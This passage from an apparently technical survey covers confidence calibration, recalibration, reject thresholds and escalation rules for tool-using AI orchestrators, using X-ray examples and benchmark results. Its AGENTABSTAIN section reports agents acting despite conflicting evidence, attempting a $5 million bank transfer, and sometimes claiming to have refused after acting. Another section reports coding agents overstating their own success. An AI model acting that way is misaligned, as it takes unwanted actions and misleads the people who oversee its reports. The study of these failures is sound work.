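*Router-R1* (2025) gives its router a short summary of each model as a starting point, which training then refines. A developer can add a model later by adding its summary to the prompt. But a summary of what a specialist model does rarely includes how often it is wrong. A better approach, suggested by Zhou and colleagues' two-stage method, is to train the orchestrator to read a tool's track record and keep that record outside the model. A developer could then replace a tool and start a new record for the replacement without changing the orchestrator's parameters.

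## Whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy

Many tools attach a confidence figure to each output. If such figures were accurate, an orchestrator could use them directly and would have less need of a track record. A tool is calibrated if, for every confidence c that it states,

Pr(the output is correct, given a stated confidence of c) = c.

If a tool's stated confidence matches its accuracy, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.80 should be right. A developer can check this only by scoring the tool's answers, so they need a log of scored cases even when the tool reports its own confidence.

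### Measuring the error

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by their stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

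Suppose a classifier states 0.97 confidence on each of 100 X-rays and is right on 80. Its ECE is 0.97 − 0.80 = 0.17. Each right answer adds 0.03² = 0.0009 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.97² = 0.9409, so the average is 0.19. If the classifier had stated 0.80 every time, its ECE would have been 0 and its Brier score 0.16, the lowest possible when every answer gets the same confidence. The difference of 0.03 between the two Brier scores is the square of the 0.17 gap. The classifier can't remove the other 0.16 while it gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

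Overconfidence of this size can decide a close vote. If classifier B in the running example reports a confidence of 0.97 in its "no" and the orchestrator uses that figure in the weighted vote, B's weight rises from 1.39 to 3.48 and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.49 to 0.11.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A tool that reports 0.80 confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting a ranking measure alongside calibration, usually AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

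These three tools are each right on 80 of 100 cases:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 when right, 0.95 when wrong | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |

The tool in the last row has the worst ECE but is the most useful, because an orchestrator that accepts only answers with stated confidence above 0.97 would make no mistakes. A developer can correct this tool's confidence figures by relabelling them, but relabelling cannot make the other two tools separate right answers from wrong ones.

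### Three confidences to check separately

An agent that uses tools involves three different confidences, and each has its own test:

- The tool's confidence in its output: compare it with the correct answers to the same cases.
- The orchestrator's confidence in the tool: compare it with the share of the tool's later outputs that prove correct.
- The orchestrator's confidence in its final answer: compare it with whether that answer is right.

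In the running example, these could be 0.97 for B's "no", 0.80 for B's reliability based on its track record, and 0.51 for the final "no" after the weighted vote. Correcting one does not correct the others.

Researchers often measure a language model's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to the tokens it writes. Mao (2026) points out in *Thesis Proposal* that a tool's output has no such probabilities, because the orchestrator did not write it. A wrong output can make the orchestrator more certain at the next step. Mao proposes discounting confidence when a tool's return differs from what the agent expected. The discount equals the probability the agent had given to that kind of return, such as a success, an error or an empty result. But a silent error counts as a success, so this check would usually miss it.

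The same agent can be underconfident in some judgments and overconfident in others. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a chore. Late in its runs, its confidence in individual steps was 0.31 too low, while its confidence in completing the task was 0.42 too high.

### Search tools raise confidence in wrong answers

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how tools affect a model's confidence in its final answer. They gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, factual questions with a search tool and mathematics problems with a code interpreter. The model answered without tools, with tools it was told to use, and with tools after reinforcement learning. The confidence figures below cover only questions the model got wrong in all three settings.

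| Questions | Tool | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, trained with tool | Confidence when wrong, no tool | Confidence when wrong, trained with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% | 43.1% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% | 27.4% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% | 18.2% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% | 19.8% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% | 77.0% | 0.97 | 0.89 |

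The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident when it used code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools' feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search usually returns something whether or not it answers the question. A specialist model is more like a search tool because it returns a reading for almost any X-ray, so it may well inflate an orchestrator's confidence too.

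These figures describe wrong answers only, and overall calibration can move the other way. On Natural Questions, a model that is right 15.5% of the time and about 88% confident has an ECE of roughly 0.7. The search-trained model's ECE was lower, at 0.53, because its accuracy had nearly tripled. Code execution also left the model poorly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.69 on the AIME competition problems.

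The search-trained model's confidence hardly depended on the quality of its search tool. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, it answered 34.8% correctly when it could search only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.610. With live web search, it answered 76.2% correctly, with an ECE of 0.213. If it was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its average confidence was about 0.96 with the Wikipedia copy and 0.97 with live web search.

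### Rewarding accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents with GRPO to state a more accurate confidence q. They first tried a reward from earlier work, similar to CSRL's Brier reward:

reward = y − λ(q − y)².

With λ = 1, the 3B model's ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.09, but its accuracy dropped from 43.1% to 22.3%. This may be because the formula gives an agent almost nothing extra for attempting a hard question. An agent that has a 20% chance of being right and states 0.20 earns 0.04 on average, while one that gives a careless wrong answer and states 0 earns 0.

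Their own reward guarantees at least 1 point for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one:

- right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

The two β values should be equal. If β₂ were twice β₁, an agent with an 80% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.67.

This reward lowered ECE on SimpleQA-verified, which was not in the training data, from 0.610 to 0.192 for the 3B model, from 0.441 to 0.150 for a 7B model and from 0.287 to 0.106 for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. All three models still had an ECE between 0.27 and 0.33 on HotpotQA.

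### Scoring the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do not rely on the agent's own statement. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), estimates the chance of success from everything the orchestrator wrote during the run:

1. Record the probability that the orchestrator gave to each token it wrote, at every step.
2. Reduce these probabilities to 48 numbers. They describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how high it is in the first and last steps, and how long the run is.
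3. Feed the 48 numbers into a logistic regression fitted to past runs with known outcomes. A reduced version keeps only the most useful numbers.

The table compares the reduced version with the agent's stated confidence and with temperature scaling, which adjusts all the token probabilities of the last step with one constant. The questions come from SimpleQA (short and factual), GPQA (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard academic problems).

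| Method | SimpleQA, ECE | SimpleQA, AUROC | GPQA, ECE | GPQA, AUROC | HLE, ECE | HLE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Last step, temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, temperature scaling achieves most of the reduction in ECE, and HTC's main advantage is better ranking. On HLE, HTC greatly reduces ECE but barely improves the ranking. A method could produce this result by giving nearly every question the same low probability. For example, if an agent is right on 10% of questions, a constant forecast of 0.10 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.09, which matches HTC's Brier score on HLE.

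The confidence of the first and last steps was most often the strongest single predictor. HTC also needs little training data. With 100 to 400 training runs on SimpleQA, it had lower and more stable errors than neural networks trained on the same data. But it needs token probabilities, which come from the orchestrator rather than its tools, so a tool's misreading of an X-ray affects the estimate only if it changes those probabilities.

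### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy that past cases support. Isotonic regression does this under a single constraint, that a higher stated confidence must never map to a lower corrected one. Suppose a tool's log contains 100 scored answers at each of five confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Correct answers out of 100 | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
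| 0.60 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 62 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 58 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.97 | 80 | 0.80 |

The tool was slightly less accurate at a stated confidence of 0.80 than at 0.70, which breaks the constraint, so the method merges the two groups and assigns both their combined accuracy of 0.60. ECE on these cases falls from 0.14 to 0. It would be somewhat higher on new cases, because the counts contain chance variation. The method cannot improve the ranking, since it keeps the answers in the same order, apart from creating ties.

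*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that corrects stated confidence with a separate isotonic mapping for each agent and domain. In its tests on medical, financial and general factual questions, GPT-OSS 20B was consistently overconfident, while Llama 3 8B tended to be underconfident or varied between domains. A single mapping for both models would have left at least one of them worse calibrated.

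TrustBench fits its mappings to scores from a language model acting as judge, so the judge's mistakes carry over to the mappings. If the judge accepts 90 of 100 answers given with 0.97 confidence when only 80 are right, the mapping corrects 0.97 to 0.90 instead of 0.80. Sharma and colleagues do not report calibration error before and after the mapping, but they do report that corrected confidence alone reduced harmful actions only marginally. Harmful actions fell to 10–13% of their original number when the system also ran other checks, such as whether citations were valid and up to date.

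### When the cases change

A mapping reflects the cases a developer used to fit it. If half of the X-rays used for fitting show the finding, a mapping for classifier A assigns 90% confidence to both its yes and its no outputs. In the earlier screening example, where 5% of X-rays show the finding, the correct figures are 32% for yes and 99.4% for no.

The ECE is 0 despite this, because every output has a confidence of 0.90 and falls into the same bin, and A's overall accuracy is still 90%. A developer has to check the yes and no outputs separately to detect the problem.

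If only the prevalence has changed, a developer who knows the new prevalence can correct the mapping without new labels. The odds that a yes is correct were 9 to 1 when half the images had the finding. Multiplying 9 by the new odds of the finding, 0.05 / 0.95, gives odds of 0.47, or a probability of 32%. This correction does not work if the tool itself performs differently on the new images, as CheXagent did when its specificity fell sharply on the RSNA pneumonia set. The developer then needs newly scored cases.

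Zhang and colleagues measured how well HTC's reduced version transfers between datasets. Fitted on SimpleQA, it had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the 0.082 of a version fitted on HotpotQA itself. Fitted on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, it had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE, against 0.031 when fitted on HLE directly. This shift made the probabilities much less accurate but barely changed the ranking, with AUROCs on HLE of 0.645 and 0.644, which suggests that a small set of new labels could have corrected them.

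Fitting on a wider range of cases helps somewhat. A version of HTC fitted on seven datasets had an ECE of 0.118 on an eighth, GAIA, which tests agents on planning and tool use. The version fitted on GAIA itself had a higher ECE, 0.142, but ranked runs better, with an AUROC of 0.686 compared with 0.647.

TrustBench's domain modules also did worse outside their own domain, with harm rates 25% to 35% higher. Each module contains checking rules as well as a confidence mapping, so the mapping may account for only part of that increase.

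### Confidence lost between steps

Even when an agent's confidence estimate is accurate, the next step can't use it unless it receives it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an uncertain decision is passed to the next component as an input that looks certain. In the paper's example, an agent chooses among three search queries. In one case it assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the same query both times, so the search tool and every later step receive no sign that the second choice was nearly a tie.

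The same thing happens in the MedRAX example, where the orchestrator passed only the phrase "pleural effusion" to the grounding model. If the classifier's top two figures had been 51% and 50% instead of 95% and 86%, the orchestrator would have passed the same phrase and the box on the X-ray would have looked just as definite.

Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of a model's internal activations along with its output. They tested this with Qwen-1.5B on HotpotQA questions and live web search. For each question, they sampled 20 answers, grouped them by meaning, and labeled the question uncertain if the answers were widely scattered. A second component then had to identify the uncertain questions from what it received. It did this better with the activations than with the answer alone, a numerical score or a written description of the doubts.

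This is early evidence for a position paper's argument, but the test measures whether the component detects inconsistent answers, not wrong ones. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain. Most commercial models also don't expose their activations, and an orchestrator could not normally read those of an X-ray classifier.

A plain number is easier to pass on. Shi and colleagues report that attaching an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. But reliability labels helped little in Yang and colleagues' tests, so it seems safer for the harness to store each tool's confidence in a separate field and apply the voting rule itself.

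### Which methods work best

Lin and colleagues compared several ways to predict, at each step of a run, whether the agent will succeed:

- Stated confidence: the agent's own forecast for the whole task.
- Recalibrated confidence: the same forecast after isotonic regression on other runs.
- Product: the agent's confidence in each step so far, multiplied together.
- Step count: a logistic regression that sees only how many steps the agent has taken.

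The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions and for Qwen3.5-9B on 512 ALFWorld runs.

| Method | HotpotQA, ECE | HotpotQA, AUROC | ALFWorld, ECE | ALFWorld, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.209 | 0.533 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 0.028 | 0.588 | 0.008 | 0.549 |
| Product | 0.084 | 0.630 | 0.193 | 0.732 |
| Step count | 0.046 | 0.562 | 0.021 | 0.755 |

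Recalibration had the lowest ECE in both tests, reducing it by 78% and 96%, but it improved ranking little or not at all. The product ranked runs best on HotpotQA. On ALFWorld, counting steps beat the agent's stated confidence on both measures, because failing runs tend to use up the 50 steps while successful ones finish early. Lin and colleagues do not present any of these methods as the state of the art, and they did not test HTC.

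Multiplying step confidences treats the steps as independent, so the product can be wrong even if each confidence is accurate. If two steps both succeed only when the same coin lands heads, they succeed together half the time, but the product is 0.25. In ALFWorld, the true success rates of the first 20 steps multiplied to 0.49, but 62% of runs had reached that point without a wrong step.

 

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents' stated confidences are useful for ranking but too high to serve as probabilities without recalibration. It suggests agents tend to justify actions they have already chosen. Even the ranking can fail. When Lin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, so it was usually more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Recalibration reduced its ECE from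 0.650 to almost 0, but only by setting the confidence for nearly every run to the average success rate.

A stronger model is not necessarily better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 71.7% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 65.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was twice as high, at 0.248.

 

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found larger gaps in programming. Three coding agents judged their own finished work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software projects. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success on 73% of tasks and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. All three now have successors. When the agents were asked to look for faults in the work instead of just reviewing it, the share of failed tasks to which they gave at least a 70%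 chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. Developers can use this method before a track record exists because it needs no labelled cases.

Fitting a mapping does not take many labels. On the HotpotQA runs, Lin and colleagues found that a mapping fitted to 25 labelled runs improved on the stated confidence in about three quarters of their trials, and one fitted to 200 did so in almost all of them.

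But using one mapping for the whole run hides errors that change from step to step. Qwen2.5-32B's forecast was 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high at the sixth. Recalibration reduced the early error but left the late one almost unchanged, because few runs last that long, so they have little influence on the mapping. All four combinations of model and task were overconfident late in the run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found a different pattern in search agents, whose ECE fell from 0.46 halfway through a run to 0.34 at the end. This may be partly because the two papers count steps differently. Only long runs, which often fail, reach a high step number, whereas every run has a halfway point and an end.

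A developer can fit separate mappings for early and late steps, though each is then based on fewer cases. Waiting for the late steps also risks missing early errors from which the agent rarely recovers. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B made its first error about a third of the way through a run, with an average confidence of 0.86 in that step. It completed the task in only 10% of those runs.

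## When to accept, check, defer or escalate

Once an orchestrator has estimated the probability that its answer is correct, it can accept the answer, run another check, defer to a specialist model or escalate to a person. The best choice depends on that probability, how harmful a mistake would be and the resources the alternatives would use.

### The threshold for accepting an answer

Suppose an accepted error costs L, escalation costs c, and the person who receives the case is always right. If the answer is correct with probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p) × L on average. The orchestrator should therefore accept only if

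(1 − p) × L < c, which means p > 1 − c / L.

If an error is 20 times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 0.95. This threshold comes from a version of the rule that *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes as the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases.

People also make mistakes. If the person is right with probability q, escalation costs c + (1 − q) × L on average, and the threshold becomes q − c / L. For a person who is right 97% of the time, escalation costs 8 on average, so the orchestrator should accept anything more than 92% likely to be right.

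The table applies both thresholds to classifiers A, B and C, assuming independent errors.

| Outputs | Share of X-rays | Average cost of accepting the likelier answer | Person always right (escalation costs 5) | Person right 97% of the time (escalation costs 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51% | 1.2 | accept | accept |
| A and B against C | 23% | 6.1 | escalate | accept |
| A and C against B | 15% | 16.0 | escalate | escalate |
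| B and C against A | 11% | 49.1 | escalate | escalate |

With the fallible person, this policy costs 4.1 per X-ray on average, compared with 9.8 for accepting everything and 8 for escalating everything.

The conflict in the running example falls under the last row. The four estimates in the earlier table put the probability of yes between 0.15 and 0.60. Neither answer gets above 0.85 under any of them, so the orchestrator escalates. When all three tools return yes, the probability of yes is 0.99 if their errors are independent and 0.98 if B and C share errors as before, so the orchestrator can accept the answer in both cases.

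Missing a disease is often worse than a false alarm. If a missed finding has a loss of 100, a false alarm 20 and escalation 5, the orchestrator should accept a yes when the probability of yes is above 0.75, and a no only when it is below 0.05. If A and C return yes and B returns no, the probability of yes is 0.84 and the orchestrator can accept. If all three outputs are reversed, the probability of yes is 0.16, which is between the two thresholds, so the orchestrator should escalate.

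All of this requires accurate probabilities. The overconfident classifier from the section on calibration, which outputs a probability of 0.97 but is right 80% of the time, passes the 0.95 threshold on every case. Accepting its answer costs 20 on average, while escalating would cost 5. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

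Classifier A in the screening programme shows why that can help. If the harness assigns 90% confidence to every output, a single threshold of 95% sends all 1,000 X-rays to a person, at a cost of 5 each. But in this programme, 99.4% of A's noes are correct, compared with only 32% of its yeses. Accepting every no and escalating the 140 yeses would reduce the average cost to 1.2 per X-ray.

### When another check is worth its price

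A further check is worth running only if its result could change the agent's decision. Its value is the expected loss if the agent chooses the best action now, minus the expected loss if it chooses after seeing the result. The check is worth running if this value exceeds the value of the resources it uses.

Suppose the orchestrator can also call classifier D, which is right 75% of the time and makes independent errors. The threshold is 0.95 and escalation has a penalty of 5.

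| Outputs so far | Probability that the likelier answer is right | If D supports that answer | If D opposes it | Value of calling D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 98.8% | 99.6%, accept | 96.6%, accept | 0 |
| A and B against C | 93.9% | 97.9%, accept | 83.7%, escalate | 2.1 |
| A and C against B | 84.0% | 94.0%, escalate | 63.6%, escalate | 0 |
| B and C against A | 50.9% | 75.7%, escalate | 25.7%, escalate | 0 |

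D is useful only when A and B disagree with C. In the sharpest conflict, D changes the probability a lot but never enough to avoid escalation, so the orchestrator should escalate to the person without consulting D. A prompt that tells the agent to verify whenever sources conflict, like the one Yang and colleagues tested, doesn't distinguish between these cases.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether language models make such choices well. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, test, assist or take over. The prompt stated how the partners behave and the penalty for each action and outcome, so they could calculate the best action for each decision.

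In 15 of the scenarios, the best first action had a slightly worse immediate result but revealed more about a partner. The last column shows how often each model chose that action.

| Model | Best decisions | All three decisions best | Chose to learn, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 |
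| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 |

Most of the models bought too many tests. In 32 scenarios where the best first move was not to test, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini in 26. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total, including 61 where no result could have improved the later decisions. In one scenario, every model except Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, as Haiku did in 8 of 42 cases.

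Models usually changed their behaviour in the right direction as the evidence changed, but they didn't always choose the right amount of protection. In one pair of scenarios, the best response was to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose more protection than needed both times, with a performance contract after the success and a guaranteed contract after the failure.

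In one of the 15 learning scenarios, a model could book the route that one adviser recommended or book both advisers' routes. Booking both cost slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860), but it revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Booking one showed whether that adviser was right, and it lowered the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. An orchestrator that logs only whether its combined answer was correct likewise has no record of which tools were right.

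Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities of the partners' hidden states in 24 of the scenarios. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. This fits the weak effect of reliability labels in Yang and colleagues' tests, and is a reason to have the harness, rather than the model, compare the losses from each option. Sol's near-perfect score shows that a model can do the comparison when the prompt contains every number, but a hospital rarely has all of them.

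### Deferring to a specialist

Chow's rule treats the cost of rejecting a case as fixed. But a specialist may be excellent on some cases and poor on others, so the cost of handing a case over varies too. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, studied how to learn the division of work from data. The system has a classifier, which predicts an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. If all errors cost the same and the expert charges nothing, the best rule is to defer on case x when

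(probability of the classifier's best answer, given x) ≤ (probability that the expert is right, given x).

The method adds one extra output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct answer and, when the expert was also right on that case, to "defer". These two probabilities compete because all the outputs must add up to 1. Suppose the classifier's best answer has an 80% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance. After ideal training, the outputs are 0.80 / 1.90 = 0.42 for the answer and 0.90 / 1.90 = 0.47 for "defer", so the system defers.

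A developer could instead train the classifier first, estimate the expert's reliability separately and compare the two, but Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is simple. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between the classes. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and doesn't separate the classes properly in either. One trained together with the rejector can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

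This objection matters less for an orchestrator such as GPT-4o, because a hospital cannot retrain it to adapt to the specialist. Comparing track records by type of question is then reasonable. With this method, MedRAX would defer to CheXagent on the CheXbench image-matching questions but not on ChestAgentBench.

When several experts are available, the orchestrator should, by the same reasoning, choose the one with the lowest expected cost. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of consulting an expert as a fee β, plus α if the expert is wrong. For example, α might be 100, and the orchestrator might be right 80% of the time for no fee, a specialist 90% for a fee of 1, and a person 97% for a fee of 5. The expected costs are then 20, 11 and 8, so the orchestrator should send the case to the person. If the person's fee were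 10, the specialist would be the better choice.

Later work covers more complicated arrangements. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites methods that consult the best few experts instead of one, and others that control how much work each expert receives. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers systems that learn during use while the experts vary. All these methods still need evidence of how the experts perform. For a new specialist model, that evidence has to come from scored cases.

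Training an agent to make such choices can make the confidence scores used for thresholds less reliable. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose between answering, calling a tool, asking the user and admitting that they cannot answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of "wrong decision but low uncertainty" cases in Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 34.5% to 70.2%. The paper's remedy gives a larger reward for correct choices when the model is also less certain about the wrong ones. Accuracy on the main test was 80.8% with this reward and 72.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the new reward also led to more hallucinated tool calls (17.8% against 5.7%).

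### Agents that carry on despite a conflict

A threshold helps only if the agent notices that a case is doubtful and then stops. Liu and colleagues tested this in AGENTABSTAIN with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one task the agent should complete and an almost identical one that contains one reason to refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%.

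Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of the pairs, the best result among 17 models, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of eight categories; models averaged 28% on it, and the best scored 40%. In one such task, the user asks the agent to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. The file's metadata gives 2024 but the official registry gives 2025, so the agent should report the mismatch and wait.

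The agents could usually do the work. In the conflict category, their success rate was 43 percentage points higher on tasks they should complete than on tasks they should decline. They had usually seen the evidence, too. In the three categories where problems appear only during the task, including the conflict category, 74% of failures came after a tool result had already shown the problem.

Higher stakes did not make the agents more careful. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Three models tried to make a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

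In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but failed to tell the user about the problem. In another 19.7% it went ahead as if nothing were wrong. In 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have refused.

AGENTABSTAIN shows that a developer cannot rely on the model to stop when it receives contradictory outputs. The harness can compare the outputs and block the next step until the case passes the threshold. The benchmark does not test whether an agent can weigh a conflict, because stopping is the correct response in every test case. An orchestrator with good track records for its tools should sometimes resolve a disagreement itself, as when A and B outvote C.

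### BOT-Orch: learning when to escalate

The thresholds so far use reliabilities that someone has already estimated. Oliver, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty*, treat the choice between an AI classifier and a person as a bandit problem, so that the system learns their reliability while it works. For each case, their method, BOT-Orch, calculates a score for every available agent, including the person:

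score = (average past reward, with recent results counting more) − λ × (alignment cost).

The alignment cost measures how far the agent's outputs are from those the task requires. BOT-Orch then picks an agent at random, giving higher-scoring agents a much higher probability, so it occasionally tries the one with the lower score.

Regret is a rule's total loss compared with always choosing the best agent. Oliver and colleagues prove that regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T. With four times as many rounds, this bound only doubles, so the bound on average loss per round halves. The procedure in the proof updates every agent's weight after each round, which requires knowing how each would have done. In their experiments, the system saw the result only for the agent it had chosen, so the bound does not directly cover what they tested.

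The triage test had 114 rounds, each with one patient from a breast cancer dataset. The first 57 patients were ordinary, and the last 57 had measurements that the researchers had altered to imitate a new population. The AI classifier was right on 98.2% of the ordinary patients and 80.7% of the others. The simulated person was right on 88.0% of the ordinary patients and 94.7% of the others. The results are averages over 30 runs.

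| Method | Team accuracy | Escalated to the person | Escalated among altered patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOT-Orch | 99.3% | 19.2% | 20.9% |
| The same without the alignment cost | 90.5% | 48.5% | 48.8% |
| UCB1 (a standard bandit rule) | 91.9% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| Random choice | 90.5% | 50.5% | 49.4% |

BOT-Orch achieved these apparently excellent results with information that no real system would have. In this test, the AI's alignment cost was the probability that it was wrong on the current patient, calculated from that patient's true diagnosis. The person's alignment cost depended on whether the patient belonged to the altered group, which a hospital would not know either.

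The figures fit this explanation. A system told exactly when the population changed, but not the diagnoses, could use the AI for the first half and the person for the second, and would be right about 96.5% of the time. BOT-Orch was more accurate and escalated only about a fifth of the altered patients, close to the 19.3% that the AI got wrong. Its escalation rate rose only from about 17.5% to 20.9% after the change. Without the alignment cost, the method was no more accurate than random choice. The test therefore shows the value of a good case-by-case warning, but not how to obtain one.

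### A score that one confident specialist can lower

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, use a warning score that doesn't need the correct answer. Their system, HetMedAgent, combines GPT-4o with two specialist models, one for written heart ultrasound reports and one for electrocardiograms. It escalates a case to a clinician when the average of three components exceeds 0.5:

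- Confidence: 1 minus the highest confidence that any specialist reports.
- Conflict: how much the specialists' findings differ in meaning, from 0 to 1. Unrelated findings score 0.5.
- Coherence: 1 minus the average similarity between consecutive steps of GPT-4o's reasoning.

The score does pick out harder cases. Of 613 cases, 114 exceeded the threshold. In a second run, with a threshold that adapted to feedback, the system escalated 97. The F1 score for predicting the risk of hospital admission was 0.89 on the cases the system kept and 0.54 on those it escalated. The table shows the ratio of the first F1 score to the second, averaged over three tasks, when Wang and colleagues removed components. A higher ratio means better separation of easy and hard cases.

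| Components | Cases escalated | F1 on kept cases / F1 on escalated cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 97 | 1.68 |
| Without coherence | 84 | 1.53 |
| Without conflict | 81 | 1.46 |
| Without confidence | 76 | 1.39 |
| Confidence only | 63 | 1.27 |

Confidence contributes the most, but its formula uses only the highest figure, so one specialist that reports 0.97 brings the component down to 0.03, however doubtful the other specialist is. The other two components must then add up to more than 1.47 to trigger escalation. If the specialists' findings are completely unrelated, conflict is 0.5, so the coherence component would have to exceed 0.97, which would happen only if consecutive reasoning steps had almost nothing in common. An agent that reasons coherently from the wrong specialist's finding would score far lower on that component, and the case would not be escalated to a clinician.

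The specialist's confidence score of 0.97 may also mean very little. HetMedAgent calculates this score from the probabilities a specialist assigns to the words it writes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures certainty about the wording, not clinical correctness, and ignores how serious a mistake would be.

A developer could fix the formula by escalating whenever the conflict component alone is high. That might cause some unnecessary escalations in HetMedAgent, where the two specialists examine different tests and can differ without contradicting each other. For tools that answer the same question, the probability from the weighted vote is a better basis for deciding when to escalate, because the other tools' votes still count when one tool is confident.

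### The people who receive the cases

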